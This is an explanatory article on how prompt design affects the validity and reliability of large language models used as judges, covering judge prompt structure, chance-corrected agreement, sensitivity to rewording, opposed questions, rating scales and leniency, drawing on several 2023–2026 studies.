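# How Prompt Design Affects the Validity of Language Models as Evaluators

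## What makes a language model a valid evaluator?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces words likely to follow it. An LLM judge is a large language model that a researcher uses to grade text, usually the output of another model. The researcher gives the judge the text and instructions for assessing it, then treats the response as data. The *judge prompt* is everything the judge receives except the text being assessed. The *verdict* is the score, choice or label used in the study.

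Language models spread quickly as judges because human evaluators are slower and more expensive. Developers use them to rank chatbots, and strategy researchers use them to code business plans, investor pitches and company disclosures. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) treats this coding as a form of measurement. On that view, the prompt is part of the measuring instrument, so changing its wording changes the instrument.

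The name "LLM-as-a-judge" dates from 2023. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare chatbot answers to 80 two-part questions, then checked its choices against about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. The GPT-4 of early 2023 is several generations old, so its error rates are a poor guide to current judges. The prompts are less dated, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still has templates with much the same structure.

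### Three tasks

Most judging takes one of three forms.

- **Scoring one answer.** The judge sees a single text and returns a number, say from 1 to 10. The literature also calls this pointwise or single-answer grading.
- **Choosing between two.** The judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, often with the option of a tie. This is pairwise comparison.
- **Assigning a label.** The judge sorts a text into a category that the researcher fixed beforehand, such as pass or fail, toxic or not toxic.

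With pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten chatbots make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Scoring each answer separately avoids this growth but can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores are more likely than relative choices to shift when the judge model changes. In their first-turn data, the two formats performed similarly. When they converted GPT-4's single scores into comparisons, these matched human votes 85% of the time without ties, the same rate as its direct comparisons. With ties included, the converted scores matched 60% of the time and the direct comparisons 66%.

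### The parts of a judge prompt

The single-answer prompt from the 2023 work is only a few sentences long, and it is a good example because many later prompts resemble it.

| Part | What it supplies | In the 2023 prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The part the model should play | "an impartial judge" |
| Instructions | The job and how to go about it | Evaluate the quality of the response; explain briefly first; be objective |
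| Rubric | The criteria | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail |
| Scale | The values a verdict can take | 1 to 10 |
| Examples | Specimen texts with their verdicts | None, only a sample of the rating format |
| Context | Background to the text | The user's question; the information that an AI assistant wrote the answer |
| Output fields | What the judge must return, and in what order | A short explanation, then the rating |

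The answer to be graded fills a slot at the end.

The rubric names six criteria without defining or weighting them, and the judge has to combine all six into one number. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. The scale has ten points, with no description of what earns a 4 or a 7. Camuffo and colleagues would like to think of the model as a trained coder who follows a codebook, with the researcher's rubric supplying the standards. This rubric specifies so little that most of the standards have to come from the model's training.

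The prompt identifies the author of the answer as an AI assistant, although nobody designed it to study authorship. This is a *stated cue*, meaning information about the author, source, history or stakes that the prompt gives to the judge. The explanation is an *extra field*, meaning output that the judge must produce besides the verdict.

### From concept to score

The property that a study wants to measure is its *construct*. Helpfulness is one, and so are toxicity and correctness. Nobody can read such a property off a text the way one reads a length off a ruler, so researchers have to build a path from the idea to the number. The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier described that path in 2001 as four levels, and Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, a set of 45 questions for documenting judge-based studies, apply it to judges. Wallach, Desai and colleagues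 (2025), in *Position*, supply a worked case, the measurement of text that demeans social groups:

1. **Background concept.** Everything that people might mean by "demeaning", for every possible group.
2. **Definition**, or systematized concept. The researcher picks particular groups and particular linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease.
3. **Indicator.** A procedure that turns texts into scores. It could be human annotators with written guidelines. In a judge-based study it is the judge.
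4. **Score.** For instance, the number of such patterns in one output.

The prompt comes between the definition and the indicator. Its rubric is supposed to carry the definition into the measuring instrument, while its role, scale, examples and output fields are parts of the instrument itself. Wallach and colleagues count annotation guidelines for human coders as measuring instruments for the same reason. If the researcher asks for a "quality" score without defining quality, the model still returns a number, but no one has specified what it measures. The usual result, which Camuffo and colleagues describe, is that the score reflects surface features such as fluency or promotional language instead of the intended criterion.

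Separating the definition from the instrument also clarifies disagreements about a score. If a reader objects that a judge's "harmlessness" ratings ignore some kind of harm, the definition may leave that harm out, in which case a better judge won't help. If the definition does cover it, the judge is missing it and the problem is with the instrument.

### Validity and reliability

*Validity* is the degree to which verdicts support the conclusions that a study draws from them about the construct. It is therefore a property of a particular use of a judge and does not automatically transfer from one study to the next. A judge that works for book reviews may be unfit for summaries that inform medical decisions. Chehbouni and colleagues criticize researchers for often treating a judge as validated by earlier work and applying it to new tasks without checking it again.

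*Reliability* is narrower. It is the degree to which repeated measurement of the same item gives the same verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for example, uses the word more broadly, to cover four things, including the validity of the judgements. Reliability and validity are worth distinguishing because a judge can have one without the other.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges. The small model Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a test-retest coefficient of 0.992 out of 1 on repeated runs over the same pairs of answers. Yet swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of pairs. The order has no bearing on which answer is better, so on those pairs the judge was consistently making the same error.

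Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge must meet two conditions. They write a judge as a function, J(x, c) = y, where x is the item, c the criterion and y the verdict. The verdict must stay the same when an edit to x leaves the construct unchanged (invariance), and it must change when an edit changes the correct verdict (sensitivity). Invariance alone is not enough, because a judge that always gives the same verdict satisfies it perfectly. Averaging scores for the two conditions does not reveal the problem, because that judge scores 1 for invariance and 0 for sensitivity, a judge that changes its verdict after every edit scores 0 and 1, and both average one half.

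To measure both invariance and sensitivity, Chen and colleagues gave seven judges scientific claims and asked whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only the register. Others widened the claim, for example from "in this basin" to "in all basins", or strengthened it, so that a method that may improve performance became one that "substantially and consistently" improved it. Human annotators decided which edits changed the right answer. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that called for a different verdict, and they detected widening more often than strengthening. The 31.9% figure depends on the cut-off the researchers applied to the judges' graded scores, which they set to keep invariance at 0.90 or above. A looser cut-off would raise sensitivity but lower invariance. The study also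 covers only one construct, overclaiming, which is rather subtle. Even so, a study that tested these judges only for stability would have missed their low sensitivity.

### Agreement with people, corrected for chance

The usual way to check a judge is to compare its verdicts with *human reference labels*, the labels people gave to the same items. The simplest statistic is the percentage of items on which the two match, but it is easy to misread because some matches would occur by chance. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while two random judges would have agreed 50% of the time. Counting ties lowered GPT-4's agreement with people to 66%, but it also lowered the chance rate to 33%.

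Cohen's kappa builds the correction in:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the people each assigned labels at random while keeping their overall rates of each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose 90 of 100 answers deserve a pass according to the human labels, and a judge outputs "pass" every time. It matches the labels on 90 answers, so pₒ = 0.90. Chance agreement is the product of the two pass rates plus the product of the two fail rates: pₑ = (1.0 × 0.9) + (0.0 × 0.1) = 0.90. Then κ = (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0, which reflects that the judge cannot tell a good answer from a bad one despite its 90% agreement.

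A second judge catches five of the ten bad answers and wrongly fails five good ones. It also agrees with the labels 90% of the time, so the raw percentage does not distinguish it from the first judge. But its pass rate is 0.9, so pₑ = (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82, and κ = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

Kappa can also be zero for a good judge. RewardBench is a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and its standard loading script for this kind of test put the better answer in position A every time. Norman and colleagues report that kappa was zero for every judge under that ordering. When the correct label never varies, pₑ equals pₒ however well the judge performs. Once the researchers shuffled the positions, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. A kappa of zero may therefore result from either the judge or the label set, and one has to check the distribution of labels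 to know which.

Norman and colleagues also report that raw agreement on MT-Bench, the question set from 2023, exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 judges. This gap overstates the effect of correcting for chance, because their raw figure leaves out items that people called a tie. The top judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. If chance agreement were one third, as the paper assumes, correcting for it would lower 0.849 only to about 0.77. The handling of ties probably accounts for much of the remaining gap.

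Kappa also doesn't measure whether a judge and people agree for the right reason. Chen and colleagues built predictors that used only the surface form of the answers, and these reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. A judge that responded to the same surface features would agree with people well above chance without measuring quality.

### How text before the verdict can change it

A judge has no separate faculty for grading. It produces a verdict by the same process that produces any other text, and Camuffo and colleagues set that process out formally. In outline:

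1. Software joins the role, rubric, context, instructions, item and permitted answers into one long sequence, s.
2. It cuts the sequence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. The model computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities: p(t | s) = exp(zₜ/T) / Σ exp(zₜ′/T), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the *temperature*, a setting that concentrates the choice on the likeliest token when it is low and spreads it out when it is high.
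4. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and returns to step 3 with the longer sequence.

The verdict is the token or few tokens that this loop produces where the format calls for a rating. Its probability depends on the entire sequence up to that point, so the sentence about who wrote the answer can affect the rating, as can the answer itself.

Minor edits to a prompt often leave the verdict unchanged, but they can flip it on borderline items. Suppose only "pass" and "fail" are possible, with z values of 2.1 and 2.0 at a temperature of 1. "Pass" then has a probability of 52.5%, so always choosing the most likely token yields a pass. If a rewording lowers the z value for "pass" to 1.9, "fail" has a probability of 52.5% and the verdict flips. If the z values had been 7 and 2, the same decrease of 0.2 would not have changed the verdict.

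Lowering the temperature does not remove this risk, although it makes a model give the same verdict more often when the same prompt is repeated. Studies that Norman and colleagues review put the repeat rate above 95% at temperature 0 and as low as 70% at temperature 1. A different prompt may still produce a different verdict that is just as repeatable.

An example from Zheng and colleagues shows how a model's judgment can depend on the text before it. A customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. GPT-4 got this right when asked directly. When asked to judge two answers, $115 and $295, it worked out the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second answer correct. Earlier text can also help. On ten mathematics questions, each shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When it first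 solved each problem separately and its solution was added to the prompt as a reference, the failures dropped to 3 of 20. These are tiny samples from an old model, so the rates mean little today, but current language models still generate each token based on the text before it.

A judge model conditions on its own earlier output as well as on the prompt. The 2023 prompt asks for the explanation first, so the model's rating is conditioned on that explanation as well as on the answer being judged. Any other field written before the rating can also influence it, including a guess about the author, and an earlier score can pull a later one towards it (*anchoring*). If a field is moved after the rating, its content can no longer influence the rating, but the request for it still can, because the prompt comes before everything the model writes.

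## Does rewording the same question change the verdict?

When a researcher rewords a judge prompt and the verdict changes, the new wording may not be the cause, because rerunning the old prompt might also have changed the verdict. To isolate the effect of wording, the researcher has to measure how often verdicts differ between runs of an identical prompt, and then how much more often they differ between two wordings.

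### Repeating an identical prompt

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to the 500 coding and mathematics questions in the Arena-Hard v2.0 benchmark. GPT-4.1 judged each pair in both orders, and Yorke combined the two verdicts into a win, tie or loss for GPT-4.1 mini. The answers, judge version and temperature (zero) stayed the same throughout.

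Rerunning the benchmark's standard prompt changed the overall score by about one point out of 100, but it changed the outcome on 21.2% of the questions. The overall score moved so little because the changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 questions moved in GPT-4.1 mini's favor and 49 moved against it. Even a change of about one point can affect a model's rank when scores are close. Three runs with the same setup placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models.

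Even at temperature zero, a model can give different outputs for the same prompt. The computation varies slightly between runs, partly through rounding, and a tiny difference can change one token and then everything that follows. The standard prompt asks for reasoning before the verdict, which probably gives these differences more chance to change it. With prompts that asked for the verdict alone, only 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes changed on a rerun.

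Most of the changes occur in close comparisons. Where a separate run had scored the two answers as tied, rerunning the prompt changed the outcome 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% where that run had shown a clear preference. Overall, this judge's repeat rate was much lower than the rates above 95% that Norman and colleagues cite for temperature 0, so a published repeat rate is a poor substitute for rerunning one's own prompt.

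Some verdicts change when the same prompt is rerun, and ignoring this variation can make the effect of a new prompt look much larger than it is. When Yorke rewrote the judging criteria to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the standard prompt. But about 20% would have changed on a rerun anyway, which leaves 6.7 percentage points for the new criteria. The rewrite also changed what the judge was told to prioritize, so the 6.7 points don't measure the effect of wording alone.

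### Measuring the effect of wording alone

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, apply a similar subtraction to prompts that differ only in their wording. Their benchmark consists of 880 items from existing datasets with human labels, and they tested 25 judges from eight developers on it. The judge sees each item under two instructions that are meant to ask for the same decision. One pair for factual accuracy reads:

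- "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only."
- "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

The statement itself is identical in both prompts. The researchers then calculate a Judge Sensitivity Score:

JSS(j, t) = (1/|Pₜ|) Σ δ(j(p), j(p′))

Here j is the judge, t is the task and Pₜ is the set of prompt pairs (p, p′) for that task. The function δ equals 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they differ, so the score is the share of pairs on which the verdict stayed the same after rewording. Despite the name, a high score means low sensitivity. The score measures the judge's reliability and doesn't show whether its verdicts are correct.

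To account for random variation, each judge sees every item four times, twice under each wording. Agreement between identical prompts is JSS_rep, agreement across wordings is JSS_para, and the main result is the difference between them:

ΔJSS = JSS_para − JSS_rep

Suppose a judge gives the same verdict on 96% of items when the prompt is repeated and on 90% when it is reworded. Rewording accounts for only 6 of the 10 percentage points of disagreement, because the other 4 occur even when the prompt is unchanged. ΔJSS is therefore −0.06.

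This subtraction understates the effect of wording when a judge is noisy. If the judge gives answer k with probability pₖ under one wording and qₖ under the other, the expected difference for an item is −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)². For a judge that always answers "yes" under the first wording and always "no" under the second, this equals −1. If a noisier judge answers "yes" 60% of the time under the first wording and 40% under the second, its more common answer also reverses, but the expected difference is only −0.04.

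Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret ΔJSS when a judge's self-agreement is below 0.90, which excludes 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task. In one excluded case, rating the coherence of summaries, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating on only 67.0% of identical prompts. Its ratings matched across wordings 61.6% of the time, compared with 79.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5. ΔJSS alone would make DeepSeek look like the more stable judge, because rewording lowered its agreement by only 5.4 points, compared with 20.6 for Haiku.

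Averaged over the remaining judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks:

| Task | Items | Possible verdicts | Mean ΔJSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 250 | 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Decide whether a statement is accurate | 250 | Yes or no | −0.057 |
| Choose the better response | 130 | A or B | −0.045 |
| Choose the more relevant passage | 250 | A or B | −0.034 |

Models from one developer tend to share training data and methods, so seven models from the same company do not provide seven independent pieces of evidence. After accounting for this, the researchers could still distinguish all four losses from zero. Only the first two losses clearly exceeded 0.02, the smallest loss the researchers consider meaningful in practice. They chose that threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

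Much of the large loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which has more boundaries for a small shift to cross. Grouping the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3) reduced the loss to 0.074.

Rewording a prompt can change a judge's ratings even when repeating it does not. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same coherence ratings when the prompt was repeated, but 33.2% of them changed when the prompt was reworded. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points on coherence and only 1.6 on factual accuracy. Among three Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were not consistently more stable.

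The software used to run the judge also affects its consistency. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Haiku a second time inside an agent harness, a program that sent it items in batches of fifty and did not let them set the temperature. On coherence, Haiku's self-agreement fell from 0.998 to 0.684 and its agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560. The difference between the two, ΔJSS, shrank from −0.206 to −0.124, which on its own would suggest an improvement even though Haiku had become less stable by both measures.

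Rewording a prompt sometimes changes the format of the output more than the judgment. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose between passages, the software could not read a verdict in 32.7% of its outputs under one set of wordings and 12.2% under the other. The researchers count these failures as disagreements, so they do not treat Sonnet's apparent loss of 15.8 points on this task as evidence about wording.

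The benchmark depends on both wordings in a pair asking for the same judgment. An automated check confirmed that they request the same set of answers and that "yes" always means the same verdict in both, but no independent person or model rated the forty pairs for equivalence. Most look like close paraphrases, and readers can check because Bellibatlu and colleagues print all the instructions, which are only a sentence or two long.

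### Larger effects in other studies

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a much bigger effect. They took judge prompts from published evaluation methods, generated four paraphrases of each, and gave all five versions to five models. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, but works with more than two sets of labels. Kappa was 0.89 across five runs of an identical prompt. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in their breakdown by task and model, and they report a lower overall figure of 0.24 in the text.

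Some of this drop may come from paraphrases that altered the meaning of the prompt. For example, one paraphrase changed the question from whether a response is understandable to whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a higher bar. People who rated the extent to which pairs of these prompts required the same task gave an average score of 76 out of 100.

However, differences in meaning probably do not explain all of the change in verdicts. Subasic and colleagues also had ten human annotators score responses using the same paraphrased instructions, and their kappa was 0.80. If the paraphrases had differed substantially in meaning, the annotators should have diverged more.

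Kappa is also on a different scale from the raw agreement in JudgeSense, so a drop from 0.89 to 0.40 is not directly comparable with a loss of 5 or 18 percentage points.

The effect of rewording depended heavily on the task. Judges were most stable when deciding whether an answer followed from evidence in the prompt, with an average kappa of 0.69. The average was 0.47 when they judged correctness against a known answer, and 0.28 when they rated the overall quality of open-ended responses from 1 to 10. This may be because evidence or a known answer leaves the judge less to infer from the wording.

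Subasic and colleagues also found that paraphrases closer in meaning, as measured by a language model's numerical representations of text, did not produce more similar verdicts (r = −0.11). This is weak evidence that similarity is irrelevant, because nearly all the paraphrases scored between 0.92 and 0.95 for similarity, and such a narrow range makes a relationship hard to detect.

Another way to reduce random variation is to compare majority verdicts over many runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two judges on ten questions with two prompts, running each combination 20 times. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. This is only a rough estimate of the effect of wording, because a judge that is almost evenly split on a question can produce a different majority by chance. One prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the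 prompts differed in more than wording.

### Asking the opposite question

An earlier version of JudgeSense, which its creators withdrew after review, included a prompt that asked whether a response contained factual errors. A "yes" to this prompt meant the opposite of a "yes" to the others, so a judge that answered both correctly was counted as inconsistent. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) deliberately use opposed questions in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* and expect opposite answers.

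Fourteen judges each checked 1,000 answers for truthfulness, 300 responses for successful jailbreaks (attempts to get prohibited help from a model), 1,000 texts for toxicity and 1,000 sentences for grammar. For each item, the judge answered a question and its negation in separate prompts, such as whether a text is toxic and whether it is non-toxic.

If every text is either toxic or non-toxic, exactly one of these questions deserves a "yes", so a judge that answers "yes" to both contradicts itself. If random variation alone caused these contradictions, they should be about as common as changes between identical runs. Hwang and colleagues checked this with GPT-5-mini, one of the most consistent judges. Its answers differed across three identical runs on 0.8% of items, but it contradicted itself across the opposed questions 5.69% of the time.

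For seven of the judges, the table gives the percentage of items on which the judge answered "yes" to both questions or "no" to both. The last column gives each judge's overall share of "yes" answers minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Lean toward "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 | −1.4 |
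| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 | −0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 59.5 | −18.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 | +0.2 |

A judge that guessed at random would contradict itself half the time. The smallest models did worse, because they often gave the same answer no matter which question they received. The large models were far more consistent, but they could still do badly on a single task, as Qwen 2.5 14B did on toxicity. On average, the 14 judges contradicted themselves more often on jailbreaks and truthfulness than on toxicity and grammar.

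A consistent judge answers "yes" once per pair, so its share of "yes" answers is 50% however many of the texts are toxic. Any departure from 50% equals half the gap between the share of pairs answered "yes" twice and the share answered "no" twice. All four Llama models leaned toward "yes" and all four OpenAI models toward "no", while the Qwen models were mixed. An inconsistent judge can still show almost no lean, as Llama 3.2 1B did because its double "yes" and double "no" answers nearly balanced.

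The wording of the question can change the results a study reports. If a judge answers "no" both when asked whether a text is toxic and when asked whether it is non-toxic, a study that asks the first question counts the text as harmless, while a study that asks the second counts it as toxic. GPT-5 gave contradictory answers on about 32 of the 300 jailbreak responses, so the choice of question could change the jailbreak rate it measures by up to 10.7 percentage points.

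GPT-5's explanations for these verdicts sometimes conflicted too. For example, one response concerned a plan to steal from a charity. GPT-5 answered "no" when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, because it was too vague. GPT-5 also answered "no" when asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, because it described a specific tactic, setting up a fake charity.

Not every double "no" is an error. An evasive answer may be neither truthful nor untruthful, and a response can be concrete in one part and vague in another. Bellibatlu and colleagues leave opposed questions out of their current benchmark because handling a negation tests comprehension rather than stability under equivalent wording. This distinction is fair, so the contradiction rates should not be read as estimates of how much an ordinary paraphrase matters. But a study with yes/no verdicts still has to ask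 its question in one direction or the other, and its results may depend on that choice.

Judges have also favored particular answer labels. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, asked Llama 2 7B whether excerpts from film reviews were positive or negative and found that it favored whichever answer was labeled "(B)". When "(B)" meant positive, it classified 100% of positive reviews correctly but only 15% of negative ones. Changing the labels to "(P)" and "(N)" changed those figures to 75% and 96%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and this particular preference is now mainly of historical interest.

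### Prompts to the judge and prompts to the model being tested

There is also evidence that researchers have exaggerated prompt sensitivity. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of it comes from how researchers grade answers. Automatic grading has often relied on rigid rules, such as comparing the words in an answer with those in a reference. Under one such rule, "fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference is "50 years". A new prompt can therefore lower a model's score just by changing how it phrases a correct answer.

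Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each with 12 prompt templates, and compared conventional automatic grading with an LLM judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, conventional grading scored the probability that the model assigned to each option. Under this method, the accuracy of Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also varied much less across templates with the judge, as the average correlation between rankings rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

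The judge's verdicts appear sound. Three people graded 3,600 of the answers, and the majority agreed closely with the judge (κ = 0.92). Rule-based grading also worked well when the rules were good enough. On mathematics problems, where the software could recognize equivalent expressions, rankings were about as stable as with the judge.

This is good evidence that older studies overstated how much prompts affect the models being tested. It does not show that the wording of a judge prompt is harmless, because the 12 templates went to the models that answered the questions. Hua and colleagues kept the judge prompt essentially the same, apart from small adjustments for each benchmark, including when they tried a second judge model on ARC-Challenge and got similar results. Bellibatlu and colleagues make the same point in reply, and add that researchers who rely on a judge to remove one source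 of sensitivity need to know how much sensitivity the judge introduces.

The task in that study was also unusually easy because the judge had the correct answer and had to decide whether the model's answer matched it. In many other studies, the judge rates qualities such as helpfulness or coherence, which have no answer key.

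## How much do rubrics, examples and rating scales matter?

Adding a rubric, supplying scored examples or changing the rating scale alters the judge's task, usually on purpose, whereas a paraphrase should leave it unchanged. The new verdicts may be better than the old ones, but a researcher has to compare both sets with human ratings or known answers to find out.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, did this for ten recent models. In the first half of the study, the judges rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Ten people had rated each sentiment sentence from 1 to 7, and fifteen had rated each toxicity sentence, so the average human rating served as the reference. The researchers wrote the judge prompt at three levels of detail:

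- The short prompt stated the task and the scale in a sentence or two.
- The medium prompt described the ends of the scale and added three scored examples.
- The long prompt described every point on the scale and added scoring principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples.

They also used four scales: 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100. Ten models, three prompts and four scales make 120 judge designs for each task.

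### Rating scales

On average, the judges' ratings differed from people's by only 0.11 points on the seven-point scale. This figure is the average bias of a design, so errors on different sentences can cancel. A judge that rates one sentence a point too high and another a point too low has zero bias. The average error on a single sentence was larger, at 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity. The 0.11 figure is relevant to a study that reports an average over hundreds of texts, but not to one that uses individual scores, for example to decide which posts to remove.

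The table gives the average size of the bias and the average error per sentence for each scale, after conversion to the 1-to-7 range.

| Scale | Sentiment bias | Sentiment error | Toxicity bias | Toxicity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

The scale from −3 to 3 worked about as well as 1 to 7 for sentiment but badly for toxicity. When scores are converted to the 1 to 7 scale, −3 becomes 1 and 0 becomes 4. That suits sentiment, because a neutral sentence belongs in the middle, but a harmless sentence belongs at the bottom of a toxicity scale. If a judge gives a harmless sentence a 0 to mean that nothing is wrong, the converted score is 4, which the instructions to the human raters defined as "moderately toxic". Vaugrante and Hagendorff think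 this is probably why judges overrated toxicity on this scale.

Switching scales while keeping the model and prompt fixed moved the average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the range. Without the −3 to 3 scale, the largest shift was 0.29 points and the average shift was 0.07. Most of the scale effect in this study therefore comes from the mismatch between that scale and toxicity.

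The two finer scales had smaller errors than 1 to 7, but part of this advantage probably comes from rounding. Each reference rating is an average of many ratings, such as 3.4, and a judge that must answer in whole numbers can get no closer than 3. If the decimals of the reference ratings are evenly spread, rounding alone gives an otherwise perfect judge an average error of 0.25 points.

Other work favors a coarser scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that LLM judges agreed most closely with people on a scale from 0 to 5. The best scale may also depend on the model. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's sentiment data, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three of the ten models on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on the scale from 0 to 100.

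### Equal accuracy, different pass rates

In the second half of the study, the same models marked 600 answers as correct or incorrect. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark that covers many fields. Each judge also received the correct answer. The researchers again used three levels of prompt detail and ran each model with low and medium reasoning effort, which makes 60 designs.

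The 60 judge designs were 96.5% accurate on average, ranging from 92.7% to 98.3%. However, the correctness labels come partly from the judges themselves. Where at least 90% of the designs agreed, the researchers used the majority verdict as the correct label, and they labeled only the remaining 47 answers by hand. All 60 designs agreed on 429 answers, so every design was scored as correct on these even if the shared verdict was wrong. On the 47 hand-labeled answers, where the designs disagreed most, average accuracy was 64.4%.

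Prompt detail hardly affected accuracy, but it changed the kind of errors the judge made. *Leniency* is the share of a judge's errors in which it wrongly passes an answer rather than wrongly failing one. Leniency was 81.3% with the short prompt and 52.4% with the long one. Each row of the table covers 12,000 verdicts, and the last two columns follow from the number of errors and the leniency.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Leniency | Wrong passes | Wrong fails |
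|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 96.6% | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| Medium | 96.8% | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
| Long | 96.0% | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |

This matters because many studies report a pass rate, and wrong passes raise it while wrong fails lower it. Take a judge that makes 21 errors on 600 answers, which is an accuracy of 96.5%. With the short prompt's leniency, about 17 of the errors are wrong passes and 4 are wrong fails. The judge passes 13 answers too many, so the measured pass rate is 2.2 percentage points too high. With the long prompt's leniency, there are 11 wrong passes and 10 wrong fails. These nearly cancel, and the pass rate is only 0.2 points too high. In general:

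measured pass rate − true pass rate = (1 − A)(2L − 1)

Here A is the judge's accuracy and L is its leniency. If 240 of the 600 answers are correct, the true pass rate is 40%. The lenient judge gives a pass rate of 42.2% and the stricter one gives 40.2%, although they are equally accurate.

A judge with a leniency close to 50% can still give the wrong pass rate on other answers, because how well its wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out depends on how many answers are correct. In this example, the stricter judge wrongly fails 10 of 240 correct answers (4.2%) and wrongly passes 11 of 360 incorrect ones (3.1%). Suppose it keeps these error rates when it marks a stronger model, with 480 correct answers out of 600. It will then wrongly fail 20 answers and wrongly pass about 4, making the pass rate 2.7 points too low. The lenient judge's pass rate would be only 0.4 points too low.

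Some of the fails counted as errors under the long prompt may not be mistakes. That prompt required the judge to check that the reasoning was sound even when the final answer matched, and to fail the whole response for one critical error. A response with a correct result but a faulty derivation could therefore pass under the short prompt and fail under the long one, even if the judge followed its instructions both times. Most labels reflect the majority verdict across all the prompts, so for those labels a stricter verdict counts as an error whenever it is in the minority.

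The errors are consistent with this. On the 124 answers where at least 90% but not all of the designs agreed, the long prompt produced 159 errors. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro made 85 of them, and in 80 of those 85 they failed an answer that should have passed. These two models may have applied the rule about reasoning more strictly than the others.

Nine of the ten models became stricter with the long prompt. The choice of model affected leniency even more, with rates ranging from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the Gemini judge may favor answers from a model by the same developer. Lowering reasoning effort barely changed accuracy or leniency.

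### Threshold and discrimination

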